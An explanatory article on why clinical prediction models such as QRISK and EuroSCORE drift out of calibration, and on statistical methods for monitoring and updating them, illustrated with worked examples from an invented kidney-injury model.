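# When and How to Update Clinical Prediction Models

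## Why clinical prediction models go out of date

A clinical prediction model is a formula or trained program that uses a patient's data to estimate the probability of a health outcome. Diagnostic models estimate the chance that a patient already has a disease, and prognostic models estimate the chance that a health outcome will occur later. QRISK estimates the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease for patients in British general practice, and EuroSCORE estimates the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery.

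Most clinical prediction models are regression equations that a research team fitted once to one set of past records. In *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021) say that models are rarely revised, and usually at arbitrary times. Meanwhile, the patients hospitals admit, the treatments they give and the information they record change. Change over time in the data, or in the relation between predictors and outcome, is called drift. It can cause calibration drift, in which the predicted risks gradually stop matching what happens to patients. An update is any change to a deployed model's parameters, inputs or structure, from changing one number to refitting the whole model.

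### From a patient's data to a decision

Take an invented model for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, during a hospital stay:

log(p / (1 − p)) = −3.2 + 0.3 × A + 0.7 × D + 0.9 × C

In this equation, p is the patient's risk, A is age in decades above 60, D is 1 for a patient with diabetes and 0 otherwise, and C is the amount by which creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, exceeds 1.0 mg/dL. The left side is the log-odds, or logit, of the risk. The right side is the linear predictor. Its first number, the intercept, sets the risk of a patient whose predictors are all zero. For a diabetic woman of 80 with a creatinine of 1.5, the sum is −3.2 + 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.45 = −1.45. Converting this log-odds to a probability gives p = 1 / (1 + e^1.45), or 19%. A man of 60 without diabetes and with a creatinine of 1.0 has a predicted risk of 3.9%.

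Suppose the hospital has a pharmacist review the drugs of every patient whose predicted risk is 10% or above, so the woman gets a review and the man does not. Choosing 10% is a judgement about harm, because it means accepting up to nine needless reviews for each patient who would have had the injury. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, insist that thresholds come from such medical reasoning and not from choosing the cut-off that maximises some statistic. Their example is ADNEX, which estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant and helps surgeons choose between conservative and more extensive surgery. Clinicians from different countries put the reasonable threshold between 5% and 40%.

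### Measuring whether the risks are right

Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients who have the outcome above those who do not. The usual measure is the AUC, also called the c-statistic. Among all possible pairs of one patient who had the outcome and one who did not, the AUC is the share in which the patient with the outcome had the higher predicted risk. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The ADNEX model had an AUC of 0.91 in 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour.

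Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. The crudest check, calibration-in-the-large, compares the totals. ADNEX had a ratio of observed to expected cases of 1.23, so there were 23% more cancers than the predicted risks added up to. Statisticians also express this error as an intercept. With η for a patient's linear predictor, *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* gives the two equations that matter:

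calibration-in-the-large: logit P(outcome) = α + η

calibration slope: logit P(outcome) = α + β × η

In the first equation, a negative α means the model overestimates risk on average. In the second, β is the calibration slope and should be 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme. With β = 0.5 and α = 0, 73% of patients with a predicted risk of 88% have the outcome, as do 27% of patients with a predicted risk of 12%.

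The Brier score combines discrimination and calibration. It is the average of (p − y)² across patients, where p is the predicted risk and y is 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if not. Lower is better. The woman with a predicted risk of 19% adds 0.66 to the sum if her kidneys fail and 0.04 if they do not. Scores from different populations are hard to compare because they depend on how common the outcome is. A model that gives every patient the average risk scores 0.25 where half the patients have the outcome and 0.09 where a tenth do.

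None of these measures settles whether using the model leads to better decisions. Net benefit comes closer, because it counts the harm of false alarms at a chosen threshold t:

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

At a 10% risk threshold, ADNEX flagged 414 women with malignant tumours and 164 with benign ones, for a net benefit of 414/894 − 164/894 × 1/9 = 0.44. Extensive surgery for all 894 women would give 0.43, and extensive surgery for none would give 0. The model is therefore only slightly better than operating extensively on everyone at this threshold, even though its AUC is high.

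### How the AUC can hide a fault in every prediction

The AUC depends only on the order of the predicted risks. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every ADNEX estimate by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, although no woman would then reach the threshold for extensive surgery.

Drift causes a milder version of the same problem. Suppose that better care roughly halves the odds of kidney injury for every patient in the invented hospital, so that the correct intercept is now −3.9. The woman's true risk falls from 19% to 10% and the man's from 3.9% to 2.0%, but the old equation still gives the old figures, so every estimate is too high. The ranking of patients by risk is unchanged, so the AUC hardly changes. A patient with a predicted risk of 15% now has a true risk of 8% but still gets the pharmacist's review.

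Poor calibration can greatly change how many people are treated. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) cites a comparison of two cardiovascular models in two million British patients. QRISK2 had an AUC of 0.771 and good calibration. A version of the older Framingham model had a slightly better AUC, 0.776, but overestimated risk. At the 20% treatment threshold then in use, QRISK2 would have selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and the Framingham model 206. Choosing the model with the higher AUC would therefore have nearly doubled the number of men treated.

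### What changes

*Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues, 2025) describes three standard types of shift. In covariate shift, or a change in patient mix, the distribution of the predictors changes while the risk for given predictor values stays the same. In target shift, the overall frequency of the outcome changes. In concept shift, the risk for given predictor values changes. The paper adds a fourth type, clinical presence shift, which is a change in which observations staff record and when.

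EuroSCORE illustrates the first two at once. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) reports its record over 317,292 heart operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Over that period, mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. The c-statistic varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline. The equation was fixed, so its average prediction rose only because its inputs changed. Patients were older, and more of them had had a recent heart attack. Surgeons may also have become more willing to operate on such patients as care improved.

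A change in patient mix alone does not worsen the calibration of a model that predicts the right risk for every kind of patient. It can still lower the c-statistic if the new patients are more alike, because similar patients are harder to rank by risk. When researchers tested 104 cardiovascular models on outside data, the median c-statistic fell from 0.76 to 0.64, and about a third of that drop came from the new patients being more alike. Real models also leave out predictors and get some relationships between predictors and outcomes wrong, and a new mix can include more of the patients they fit badly.

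Outcomes can also become less common gradually, as cardiovascular disease has in British primary care. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) reports that its model began to overpredict slightly as the date of prediction moved later, in line with that trend.

The relation between predictors and outcome can change over time. For Covid-19, Jenkins and colleagues anticipated in January 2021 that vaccination, acquired immunity and mutation of the virus might change how strongly each predictor was associated with a patient's risk. They also cite a reanalysis of EuroSCORE in which the coefficients, when allowed to vary, changed over the years. This kind of drift is harder to correct than a general fall in risk, because lowering every prediction by the same step leaves the predictors' weights wrong.

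Changes in measurement and recording are the least visible, since the patients and their illnesses may be unchanged. Jeanselme and colleagues found that, among intensive care patients who went on to do well, those admitted at weekends had fewer laboratory tests than similar patients admitted on weekdays. A model that treats a missing test as a sign of health, or frequent tests as a sign of concern, depends on such habits. In *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction*, Pike (2026) added features for the timing and frequency of measurements to a mortality model from one hospital. These features raised the AUC from 0.870 to 0.876 in that hospital's later patients, but brought no clear benefit in 43,878 patients from 204 other hospitals (0.819 without them, 0.818 with them). They did help when Pike trained the model on the multi-hospital data, which suggests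 that the problem was learning one hospital's routine.

Changes in data recording may deserve more attention than they get. *Validation is not enough*, a July 2026 study of clinical AI systems after deployment, found that missing inputs, late data and features that were no longer available were more closely associated with loss of calibration than shifts in demographics or outcome frequency. These associations may not be causal, because a hospital that reorganises its records often changes its care in the same months.

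### The kidney injury study of 2017

Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) gave an early demonstration of calibration drift across modelling methods in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*. They used 2003 admissions to United States Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals to develop seven regression and machine learning models for hospital-acquired kidney injury, including logistic regression, random forests (averages of many decision trees) and neural networks. They then tested the models, without updating them, on admissions from the next nine years.

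Discrimination held for all seven models, with c-statistics around 0.75, but calibration got worse. Over the period, the incidence of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. That fall alone would make a model that was right on average in 2003 overpredict by about a quarter in 2012. The fall is hard to attribute to healthier patients, because patients were getting older and more of them had diabetes or a history of cancer.

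Overprediction grew year by year in the regression models but stayed small and stable in the random forest and the neural network. These two models also stayed calibrated over a range of predicted risk that covered more of the admissions. Davis and colleagues linked the growing overprediction to the falling injury rate, and the differences between methods to changes in how the predictors related to the outcome.

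The evidence does not show that machine learning models stay accurate longer than regression models, and the type of algorithm is a poor guide to how long a model will last. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017), a thesis from the same project, also examined models that predict death within 30 days of admission. A logistic regression with an L2 penalty, which holds the coefficients closer to zero, drifted about as little as the random forest. A November 2025 review, *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, describes a study of hospital readmission in which logistic regression stayed better calibrated in later patients, with calibration slopes near 1, compared with 0.88 to 0.93 for tree-based models. The lower slopes may have little to do with drift, since a model that fitted noise in its development data also gives predictions that are too extreme.

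Later evidence gives more support to the finding that calibration fails while the ranking of patients stays stable. *Validation is not enough* reports that, in systems in actual use, calibration worsened earlier and more than discrimination.

### A changing model and a changing prediction

"Updating" has several meanings in this literature. One is recalculating a patient's risk from new data, which leaves the model itself unchanged. For example, if the 80-year-old woman's creatinine climbs from 1.5 to 2.5 on her second day in hospital, the same equation gives 37% instead of 19%. A review from October 2026, *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset*, lists an "update mode" for each system, such as "real-time" or "6-hourly", meaning how often the software recalculates a patient's risk. A system that updates in real time in this sense can still be using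 the coefficients from its first year a decade later.

Updating a model over calendar time changes its equation. If the maintainers lower the intercept to −3.9 after care improves, a patient who arrives next year with the same admission values as the woman gets a prediction of 10%. Jenkins and colleagues use the term "dynamic model" only for models that change in this way.

Personalisation fits a model more closely to one hospital or one patient than to the whole population. A referral centre whose patients are sicker in ways that the three predictors miss might need an intercept of −2.8, which would put the woman's estimated risk at 26% on the same day that the first hospital puts it at 19%. Fitting to a single patient goes further, for example by estimating her usual kidney function from her own earlier records. A hospital can adapt a model at installation and never update it, so a personalised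 model can still go out of date. Each of these practices needs its own evidence. For example, a trial in which hourly recalculation caught kidney injury sooner would give no reason to re-estimate the coefficients every year.

### Waiting for the outcome

All the measures above need labels, meaning patients' observed outcomes, which are available only after a delay. Kidney injury can be detected within days, but death within 30 days takes a month to confirm or rule out, and the outcome that QRISK predicts takes ten years. A hospital can see immediately that its patients are getting older or that a laboratory test has disappeared from the record, but it needs enough labels to detect that patients with the same characteristics now have a different risk. Monitoring methods differ mainly in how they handle this delay.

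The delay also means that a model can already be out of date when it is first used. Jenkins and colleagues give the example of a team fitting a model to five years of data in which the outcome steadily becomes more common. The model will predict risk accurately for the middle of that period but underestimate it by the end. The lag is longer for a ten-year outcome, because the most recent patients with complete follow-up entered the data a decade ago.

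## Detecting that a model's performance has changed

Outcomes arrive late, and a month with fewer kidney injuries than a model predicted may reflect drift or only chance. In *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022) recommend the methods that hospitals already use to monitor quality of care, many of which began in manufacturing. They distinguish common-cause variation, which occurs even in an unchanged system, from special-cause variation, which comes from a real change. A good monitor raises an alarm soon after a real change and seldom at other times. These aims conflict, and monitoring methods differ largely in how they balance them.

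### What to choose before monitoring starts

The maintainer has to choose a quantity to monitor, the window of recent patients used to calculate it, the limit that triggers an alarm, and the false alarm rate the hospital will tolerate.

The quantity being monitored should get worse whenever the model does. This rules out the AUC and also the Brier score, which can improve when predictions become too high. Suppose that 1,000 patients each have a predicted risk of 10%. If 100 of them have the outcome, the Brier score is 0.090. If only 80 do, the predictions are too high, but the score improves to 0.074 because rarer outcomes are easier to predict. Comparing observed with expected events would reveal the problem, since only 80 events occurred when 100 were expected.

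Whether monitoring detects a change can depend on which performance measure is used. Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, trained models for delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals and tested them on later years. Neither the AUC nor the net benefit changed significantly between years, but the calibration curves for delirium and sepsis shifted. Some of that shift may be noise, because delirium and sepsis each affected only about 1% to 2% of patients, compared with 16% and 23% for kidney injury, so their curves were based on far fewer events.

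A short window responds quickly to change but contains few events. A single test at the 5% level needs about 2,200 patients to have a 90% chance of detecting a fall in true risk from 10% to 8%. A large hospital may admit that many in two months and a small one in a year. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* used a sliding window of 2,000 patients to recalibrate or retrain a model of survival in hospitalised Covid-19 patients. Sample-size formulas and a search over the study's own data guided the choice of window size.

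Changes in performance are harder to detect in subgroups. *Emerging algorithmic bias*, a study of surgical models between 2014 and 2023, monitored performance across the whole patient population and notes that this is current practice. An overall figure can look right while the model overpredicts for one group and underpredicts for another. Monitoring each group separately can reveal this, but a group that makes up a tenth of admissions takes ten times as long to provide the same number of patients, and each extra group increases the chance of a false alarm.

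### One test and twelve tests

The alarm limit and the false-alarm rate depend on each other. Suppose again that a model expects 100 events among 1,000 patients of equal risk, and that 80 occur. The standard deviation of the count is the square root of 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 9.5, so

z = (80 − 100) / 9.5 = −2.1

If the model is still right, a gap this large in either direction has a probability of about 3.5%, so a test at the 5% level, which raises an alarm when z is beyond ±1.96, would raise one here. When patients have different risks, the sum of p × (1 − p) over all patients replaces 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9 in the calculation.

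The z-value measures how clear a difference is, but it is a poor measure of the difference's size. Among 100,000 patients, 9,800 events instead of an expected 10,000 also give z = −2.1, although the difference between a risk of 9.8% and 10% would matter to almost nobody. Whether to update the model after an alarm is therefore a separate decision.

Now suppose the hospital repeats the test every month on new patients and nothing has changed. The chance of at least one false alarm in 12 independent tests is 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%. A department that monitors ten models this way should expect about six false alarms a year. If the tests use overlapping windows, their results are correlated, so the chance of at least one false alarm is lower than for the same number of independent tests.

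The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. With 12 tests, the limit rises from 1.96 to 2.87 standard errors, and the alarm sounds at 72 events or fewer instead of 81. If the true risk has fallen to 8%, the chance of detecting the change in any one month drops from 57% to 19%, and the average time to detection grows from under two months to more than five. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026), which simulated 30-day monitoring periods, likewise found that the correction greatly reduced false alarms but often made detectors less sensitive.

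### Control charts and CUSUM

A control chart plots a statistic over time between limits that mark its normal range. The oldest kind, the Shewhart chart, usually has limits three standard deviations from the expected value, and each point is assessed without regard to the others. A chart's in-control average run length is the average number of points before a false alarm when nothing has changed. With three-standard-deviation limits, this is about 370, or one false alarm in about 30 years of monthly checks. In the example, however, a fall in risk from 10% to 8% would take about six months to detect.

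Much of that delay comes from ignoring earlier months. Four successive counts of 82 are strong evidence of a change, but none of them crosses a limit of 71. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the shortfalls. Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift*, give the standard formula, which for a fall in events becomes

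C(i) = max(0, C(i−1) + expected − observed − K)

The chart raises an alarm when the sum C exceeds a limit H. K is half the smallest shift the maintainer wants to detect quickly, so for a fall from 100 events a month to 80, K is 10. While the model is right, each month subtracts 10 on average and C stays near zero. After the fall, each month adds about 10. Three months with exactly 80 events take C to 10, 20 and 30, so it passes a limit of 23 in the third month. With that limit, and a matching chart for increases, false alarms are about as rare as on the Shewhart chart, but the average delay is three months instead of six.

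The gain depends on choosing K well. If the count falls only to 95, each month subtracts 5 on average, and the chart may not signal a change for years. Gomon (2022), in *CGR-CUSUM*, warns that misjudging the size of the shift can cause false alarms and long delays, and proposes a chart that estimates the size from the data. Another option is the exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), which gives observations less weight as they age.

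*KAISEN* (2026), a system for auditing clinical risk models, reports the effect of the alarm limit in 48 monitoring runs across 16 diseases. Each run had 40 windows, with an artificial shift introduced at the 20th.

| Alarm limit, in standard deviations | Shifts detected, of 48 | Median delay, in windows | False alarms | Average windows to a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41 | 0 | 59 | 10 |
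| 6 | 40 | 1 | 27 | 21 |
| 8 | 38 | 2 | 11 | 52 |

Doubling the chart's limit removed four-fifths of the false alarms, but the chart detected the shift in three fewer runs and detection took two windows longer. That trade-off seems worthwhile if a window lasts a week, but not if it lasts a quarter. The delay figures exclude runs in which the chart missed the shift.

Monthly totals also throw away information about which patients had the outcome. Franck and colleagues build a CUSUM from individual predictions, generalising a chart that Steiner and colleagues introduced in 2000 for surgical results. It compares two hypotheses for each patient: that the predicted risk p is right, and that the true risk is g, where

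g = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

On the log-odds scale, this is the calibration equation from the previous section with intercept log δ and slope γ. Setting δ = 0.5 and γ = 1 describes care that halves every patient's odds. Each patient adds to the sum the logarithm of a ratio, the probability of their outcome under g divided by its probability under p. The 80-year-old woman with a predicted risk of 19% has a g of 10.5%. If her kidneys stay healthy she adds 0.10 to the sum, and if they fail she subtracts 0.59. A man with a predicted risk of 3.9% adds only 0.02 by staying healthy, because the two hypotheses give him similar risks.

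All these charts need a sound baseline. Franck and colleagues tested theirs on a neural network that distinguishes photographs of vehicles from photographs of animals. Its initial predictions were far too extreme, with a calibration slope of 0.17, so they had to recalibrate it before monitoring. They also note that quality-control charts use a fixed target or an estimate from an initial period, whereas software for drift detection often uses the running average of all data so far, which moves with the drift and can partly hide it. To account for seasonal change, Feng and colleagues suggest modelling the expected seasonal pattern and charting deviations from it.

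### Tests that allow constant checking

Some sequential tests, called anytime-valid, let a maintainer check a model after every patient and still limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. Suppose the hospital multiplies together the ratios behind Franck and colleagues' scores and never resets the product. While the model is calibrated, each ratio has an expected value of 1, so by Ville's inequality the product has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often anyone checks it.

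Such a test is slow to detect drift after a long period without it. Among patients with a 10% risk, the logarithm of the product falls by about 18 for every 1,000 patients while the model is right, and rises by about 15 per 1,000 once the odds have halved. With 1,000 patients a month, if the odds halved after a year without drift, the product would take more than another year to reach 20. The CUSUM avoids this delay by never going below zero, but it loses the lifetime guarantee and will raise a false alarm if it runs for long enough. Other methods restart the count at many possible dates of change, but need stronger evidence to raise an alarm.

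*When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) presents PITMonitor, an anytime-valid monitor for calibration. When drift began in part of the data and then expanded, PITMonitor detected it in 96.2% of runs but took an average of 1,919 observations, nearly two months of admissions at the example hospital. It is insensitive just after launch and can miss changes that are brief or quickly reverse. The paper suggests running a faster detector alongside it, although the faster detector would have a weaker guarantee.

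The same mathematics can also put bounds on how bad the model's errors have become. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) describes a method in which the maintainer chooses a measure of error and the largest acceptable increase in it. The method calculates confidence limits that remain valid each time the data are checked, and it raises an alarm only when they show an increase larger than that tolerance. A difference between 10% and 9.8% would then cause no alarm, even with millions of patients. The choice of measure still matters, because a bound on the Brier score could miss overprediction for the reason given above. If the limits cover every patient since launch, years of good predictions also dilute the effect of a recent fault.

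### The Davis detector of 2020

After an alarm, the maintainer still has to decide which data to use for an update. In 2020, Davis and colleagues, who had earlier documented calibration drift in the kidney injury models, published a detector that addresses both detecting a change and choosing the data. It processes patients one at a time, as each outcome becomes available.

The detector maintains a calibration curve, which converts each predicted risk p into the risk c that recent outcomes suggest. In a simple version, the curve has an intercept a and a slope b:

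logit c = a + b × logit p

For a model with perfect calibration, a is 0 and b is 1. After each outcome y, online gradient descent moves both numbers a small step in the direction that would have made the curve fit that patient better:

a becomes a + r × (y − c)

b becomes b + r × (y − c) × logit p

The learning rate r sets the size of the step. With r = 0.01, the update for the woman whose predicted risk was 19% and whose kidneys stayed healthy moves a from 0 to −0.0019. If care has halved the odds of injury, updates from thousands of patients move a towards −0.7. A larger r makes the curve follow a change sooner, but also makes it follow more noise. Because of this trade-off, Davis and colleagues used an optimised form of gradient descent.

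Each new patient's error is then the absolute difference between p and c. Once the curve has caught up with the improved care, the woman's error is about 9 percentage points and the lower-risk man's is about 2. The error is measured against c instead of the patient's actual outcome because an outcome is always 0 or 1, which would hide a gap of a few points.

The errors go into an adaptive sliding window, which grows while they remain stable. The best-known algorithm of this kind, ADWIN, tries many ways of splitting the window into an older and a newer part. It compares the average errors of the two parts with a limit that depends on their sizes:

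limit = √((2/m) × σ² × ln(2/δ′)) + (2/(3m)) × ln(2/δ′)

Here n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of older and newer patients, m is 1 / (1/n₀ + 1/n₁), σ² is the variance of the errors, and δ′ is the tolerated false-alarm probability divided by the total number of patients in the window. Suppose there are 4,000 older patients, the errors have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and the tolerated probability is 5%. For the split to count as a change, the average error must rise by 9.2 points with 100 newer patients, 2.3 points with 500, and 0.9 points with 2,000. A severe fault can therefore cause an alarm quickly, while a mild one has to persist, and nobody has to choose a window length in advance.

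When the average error rises by more than the limit, the detector raises an alarm and drops the older part of the data. The remaining patients form the window used to update the model.

Davis and colleagues report that the system detected calibration drift accurately in both simulations and case studies. In the simulations, the windows of data it provided for updating consisted mainly of patients from after the drift began, but the remaining patients can still affect the update. For example, if a fifth of the window dates from before the odds of the outcome halved, re-estimating the intercept on that window would lower it by about 0.5 instead of the 0.7 needed.

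The false-alarm rate also needs checking for each model. ADWIN's guarantee assumes independent observations, but the errors of successive patients are not independent because they all come from the same slowly moving curve. A maintainer can estimate the real rate by simulating outcomes from the model's own predictions and counting the alarms, which are all false because the model is perfectly calibrated to those outcomes.

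Davis and colleagues designed the detector for models from a variety of learning algorithms. Its curve is a form of logistic regression, but it needs only outcomes and predicted risks, which can come equally well from a random forest or a neural network. Franck and colleagues therefore describe the detector too narrowly when they say it is limited to logistic regression.

### Calibration tests and refitted coefficients

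For a regression model, the maintainer can refit the equation on recent patients and test whether the coefficients have changed. Schnellinger, Yang and colleagues compared this approach with calibration regression, which estimates the calibration intercept and slope and tests whether they differ from 0 and 1. They simulated data resembling deaths after lung transplantation, with ten predictors. Across scenarios, they kept everything fixed, varied the outcome frequency between 10% and 20%, varied one coefficient between 0.2 and 0.4, or varied both.

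Calibration regression tended to detect changes sooner than the direct approach, and a larger proportion of its claims were correct. Both methods did well in large samples, but neither did well when the outcome frequency and a coefficient changed together. Schnellinger and colleagues favour calibration regression for detecting a change in the overall frequency of the outcome and the direct approach for detecting a change in a predictor's effect.

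Calibration regression needs fewer patients than a full refit because it estimates only two numbers, however many predictors the model has. Suppose a new treatment removes the extra risk from diabetes in the invented kidney model. The predictions would then be too high for diabetic patients and right for everyone else. Calibration regression uses only the predicted risk, so it treats a diabetic patient at 15% the same as an older non-diabetic patient at 15% and understates the error for diabetic patients. The detector of Davis and colleagues has the same weakness, because its curve also depends only on the predicted risk. A refit would show the diabetes coefficient falling from 0.7 towards zero, provided the recent data include enough diabetic patients with kidney injury.

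Feng and colleagues describe a related family, generalised likelihood ratio tests, which compare the original model with one refitted on data from each possible date of change onward. These tests detect a change in the relation between predictors and outcome but not a change in patient mix alone, which helps in finding the cause. A hospital cannot apply them directly to a neural network, but it can apply them to a small recalibration model fitted to the network's predictions.

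Feng and colleagues simulated a model that forecasts blood pressure. At the 30th patient, they changed the relation between inputs and outcome and slightly changed average blood pressure at baseline. The alarm came five patients later, at the 35th. The delay would likely be far longer for a clinical risk model, because a continuous measurement such as blood pressure gives much more information per patient than whether an uncommon event occurred.

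### Detection strategies on stroke and heart attack data

Most of this evidence comes from simulations, where researchers know when the drift began. *Temporal Drift in Action* (2026) compared strategies for deciding when to recalibrate a model, using real records from Connected Bradford, a collection of linked health data in England. The model was a logistic regression for ten-year risk, similar to QRISK2. The study assessed it every month from 2008 to 2015 and recalibrated it whenever a strategy's threshold was crossed.

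Calibration worsened over the period, and the distribution of the residuals (the differences between outcomes and predictions) shifted from the original. Updating the model when a performance measure crossed a threshold led to the most accurate and stable predictions, and using a threshold on residuals did about as well. Recalibrating at fixed intervals was reasonably accurate and made the workload predictable, so a small team would lose little by doing that instead.

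The ranking does not apply directly to live use. A hospital monitoring performance each month would not have full ten-year outcomes for patients assessed in 2015 until 2025. The study acknowledges this problem and points to methods that detected drift without long-term outcomes. It lists "discrimination error" among them, but this cannot mean the AUC, which requires outcomes. For a ten-year prediction, such methods may be the only ones to give a prompt warning.

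### Why changed inputs are weak evidence

Inputs are attractive to monitor because they are available immediately. The usual approach compares each input's recent distribution with its distribution in a reference period. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) calls this data monitoring and distinguishes it from model monitoring, which uses performance measures where labels exist and otherwise compares the distribution of the model's predictions over time.

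A change in inputs can be harmless. If the hypothetical hospital opens a ward for older patients, average age and average predicted risk both rise, but an equation that predicted risk correctly at every age will still do so.

*A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a model used by Clalit Health Services in Israel to predict the risk of hospitalisation, so that nurses can follow up the chronic patients who most need it. In mid-2023, the monitoring system detected a shift in the values of lactate dehydrogenase, a blood marker of tissue damage. A later simulation compared predictions with and without a correction for the shift. After 18 months, the predicted risks differed by more than 0.1 percentage points in nearly 10% of patients and by more than 1 point in about 1%. The alarm was correct, but the effect on most patients was tiny because the model gave this test little weight. The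 same fault in a more heavily weighted input could have done serious harm.

A model's performance can also worsen while its inputs stay the same. For example, if better care halves the odds of kidney injury among patients with the same ages, diagnoses and creatinine values as before, the distribution of predictions won't change, and the model will overestimate their risk. Comparing inputs or predictions over time cannot reveal this problem, however many patients are included.

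In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), a classifier's precision (the share of flagged cases that had the outcome) fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, while no label-free monitor gave a reliable signal. Some alerts occurred, but they appeared even before the drift and did not follow its size. Chance alerts were likely because the simulation tested 22 inputs at every step. With 22 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm at each step is 68%.

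Small samples can also cause false alarms. Many teams use the population stability index (PSI), which divides an input's values into bins, multiplies the change in each bin's share of patients by the logarithm of the ratio of the new share to the old, and adds up the results. A common rule treats a PSI above 0.1 as a sign of change. With ten bins and a large reference sample, chance alone takes the PSI above 0.1 about 35% of the time for 100 new patients and about 2% of the time for 200. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* similarly found that the PSI gave frequent false alarms below about 200 samples and steadier results above that.

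Some teams chart variable importance, a measure of how much each input contributes to the predictions. Feng and colleagues caution against reading too much into it, because the usual measures describe how the existing model uses an input. An input's importance may rise only because more patients have extreme values of it, even if it has become less predictive of the outcome.

Monitoring a model's inputs is most useful for detecting faults in the data supply. When a laboratory changes its units or a record system stops sending a field, the inputs change greatly and immediately, and staff can often fix the fault without changing the model.

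### While the labels are missing

Waiting for outcomes adds to the time any outcome monitor takes to detect a change. For a model that predicts death within 30 days, outcomes for January's patients are complete only at the beginning of March. If the CUSUM needs three months of data to detect a change that begins in January, it raises an alarm in early May.

*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* measured the effect of label delay with 300 patients a day and a detector that raised an alarm when precision fell by more than 5%. With a one-week delay, the alerts lagged the drift by several steps of about 1.7 days each. With a one-month delay, the detector never raised an alarm, but the simulation lasted only about 33 days, so the labels came too late to show whether it would eventually have done so. The paper considers a one-year delay the most realistic for mental-health outcomes.

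Assessing a model only on the outcomes known so far is a mistake, because bad outcomes are often known first. A death on day 3 is known that day, but survival to 30 days takes the full month to confirm. Among patients admitted last week, the only ones with a known 30-day outcome are those who died, so a monitor that counted only those cases would show 100% mortality. The maintainer should either wait until follow-up is complete for the whole window or use a method designed for incomplete follow-up.

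Survival charts update continuously, rising at each death and falling between deaths as expected deaths accumulate. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) compared them with an ordinary yes-or-no CUSUM on breast cancer data from 15 treatment centres. The yes-or-no chart ran 36 time units behind because it had to wait for each patient's follow-up to end. The methods also flagged different centres. Only two centres caused an alarm on every chart, while a third did so only on the yes-or-no chart and a fourth only on the survival charts. The study monitored centres, but a hospital can use the same calculation to monitor a model by taking the expected deaths from the model's predictions.

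Feng and colleagues suggest monitoring an earlier outcome instead of the late one. For a model of 30-day survival, the hospital could check how well the predictions rank patients by survival to five days. They argue that this substitute need not meet the standards required in a drug trial, because a false alarm leads only to an investigation. The substitute can still miss a change that affects only later deaths. Fewer patients die within five days than within 30, so each window also contains less information.

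Teams can also estimate a model's current performance from older patients whose outcomes are known, giving more weight to those who resemble today's patients. This can show how a new patient mix would affect calibration. It assumes that similar patients still have the same risk, so it misses changes in risk that occur without a change in the model's inputs. Even when all outcomes are known, measured performance can be misleading if staff acted on the predictions and prevented some of the outcomes.

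Hospitals can track the number of alerts a model produces without any outcome labels. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues report that alerts from one sepsis model more than doubled during the Covid-19 pandemic, and the hospital had to shut the service down. A jump like that is reason to investigate long before anyone can calculate a calibration slope. Some changes are known even earlier, and Feng and colleagues advise the people who monitor models to join the hospital's mailing lists, where notices of new treatment policies appear before the first affected patient arrives.

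## When the model has influenced the outcomes it is judged on

The monitoring methods in the previous section treat each patient's outcome as evidence about whether the prediction was accurate. But clinical predictions usually go to people who can act on them and change the outcome. If a high predicted risk prompts a treatment that works, the patient avoids the outcome and the prediction looks too high. Van Calster and colleagues point out that a model's predictions are based on data from patients whom the model had not yet influenced, so they may become inaccurate once staff use them. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) reviews the general phenomenon, which machine learning researchers call performative prediction.

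### How a useful model comes to look wrong

Suppose a model correctly predicts that 1,000 patients each have a 40% risk of some outcome if nobody treats them. The hospital offers treatment at a predicted risk of 30% or above, and 800 of the patients receive it. Treatment halves the risk, so 160 of the treated patients and 80 of the 200 untreated patients have the outcome, a total of 240, or 24%. The model has helped to prevent 160 outcomes, but in a calibration check it appears to overpredict risk, with 400 events predicted and 240 observed.

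Better care for everyone, unrelated to the model, could have produced the same totals, in which case the maintainer should lower the predictions. But if staff are treating patients because of the predictions, the maintainer should not lower them, because that would remove the reason for the treatment.

A model refitted on these 1,000 patients predicts a 24% risk. That is below the 30% threshold, so treatment stops and 400 of the next 1,000 patients have the outcome. Another refit restores the prediction to 40%, and treatment resumes. Over a full cycle, 32% of patients have the outcome, compared with 24% if the maintainer had not refitted the model.

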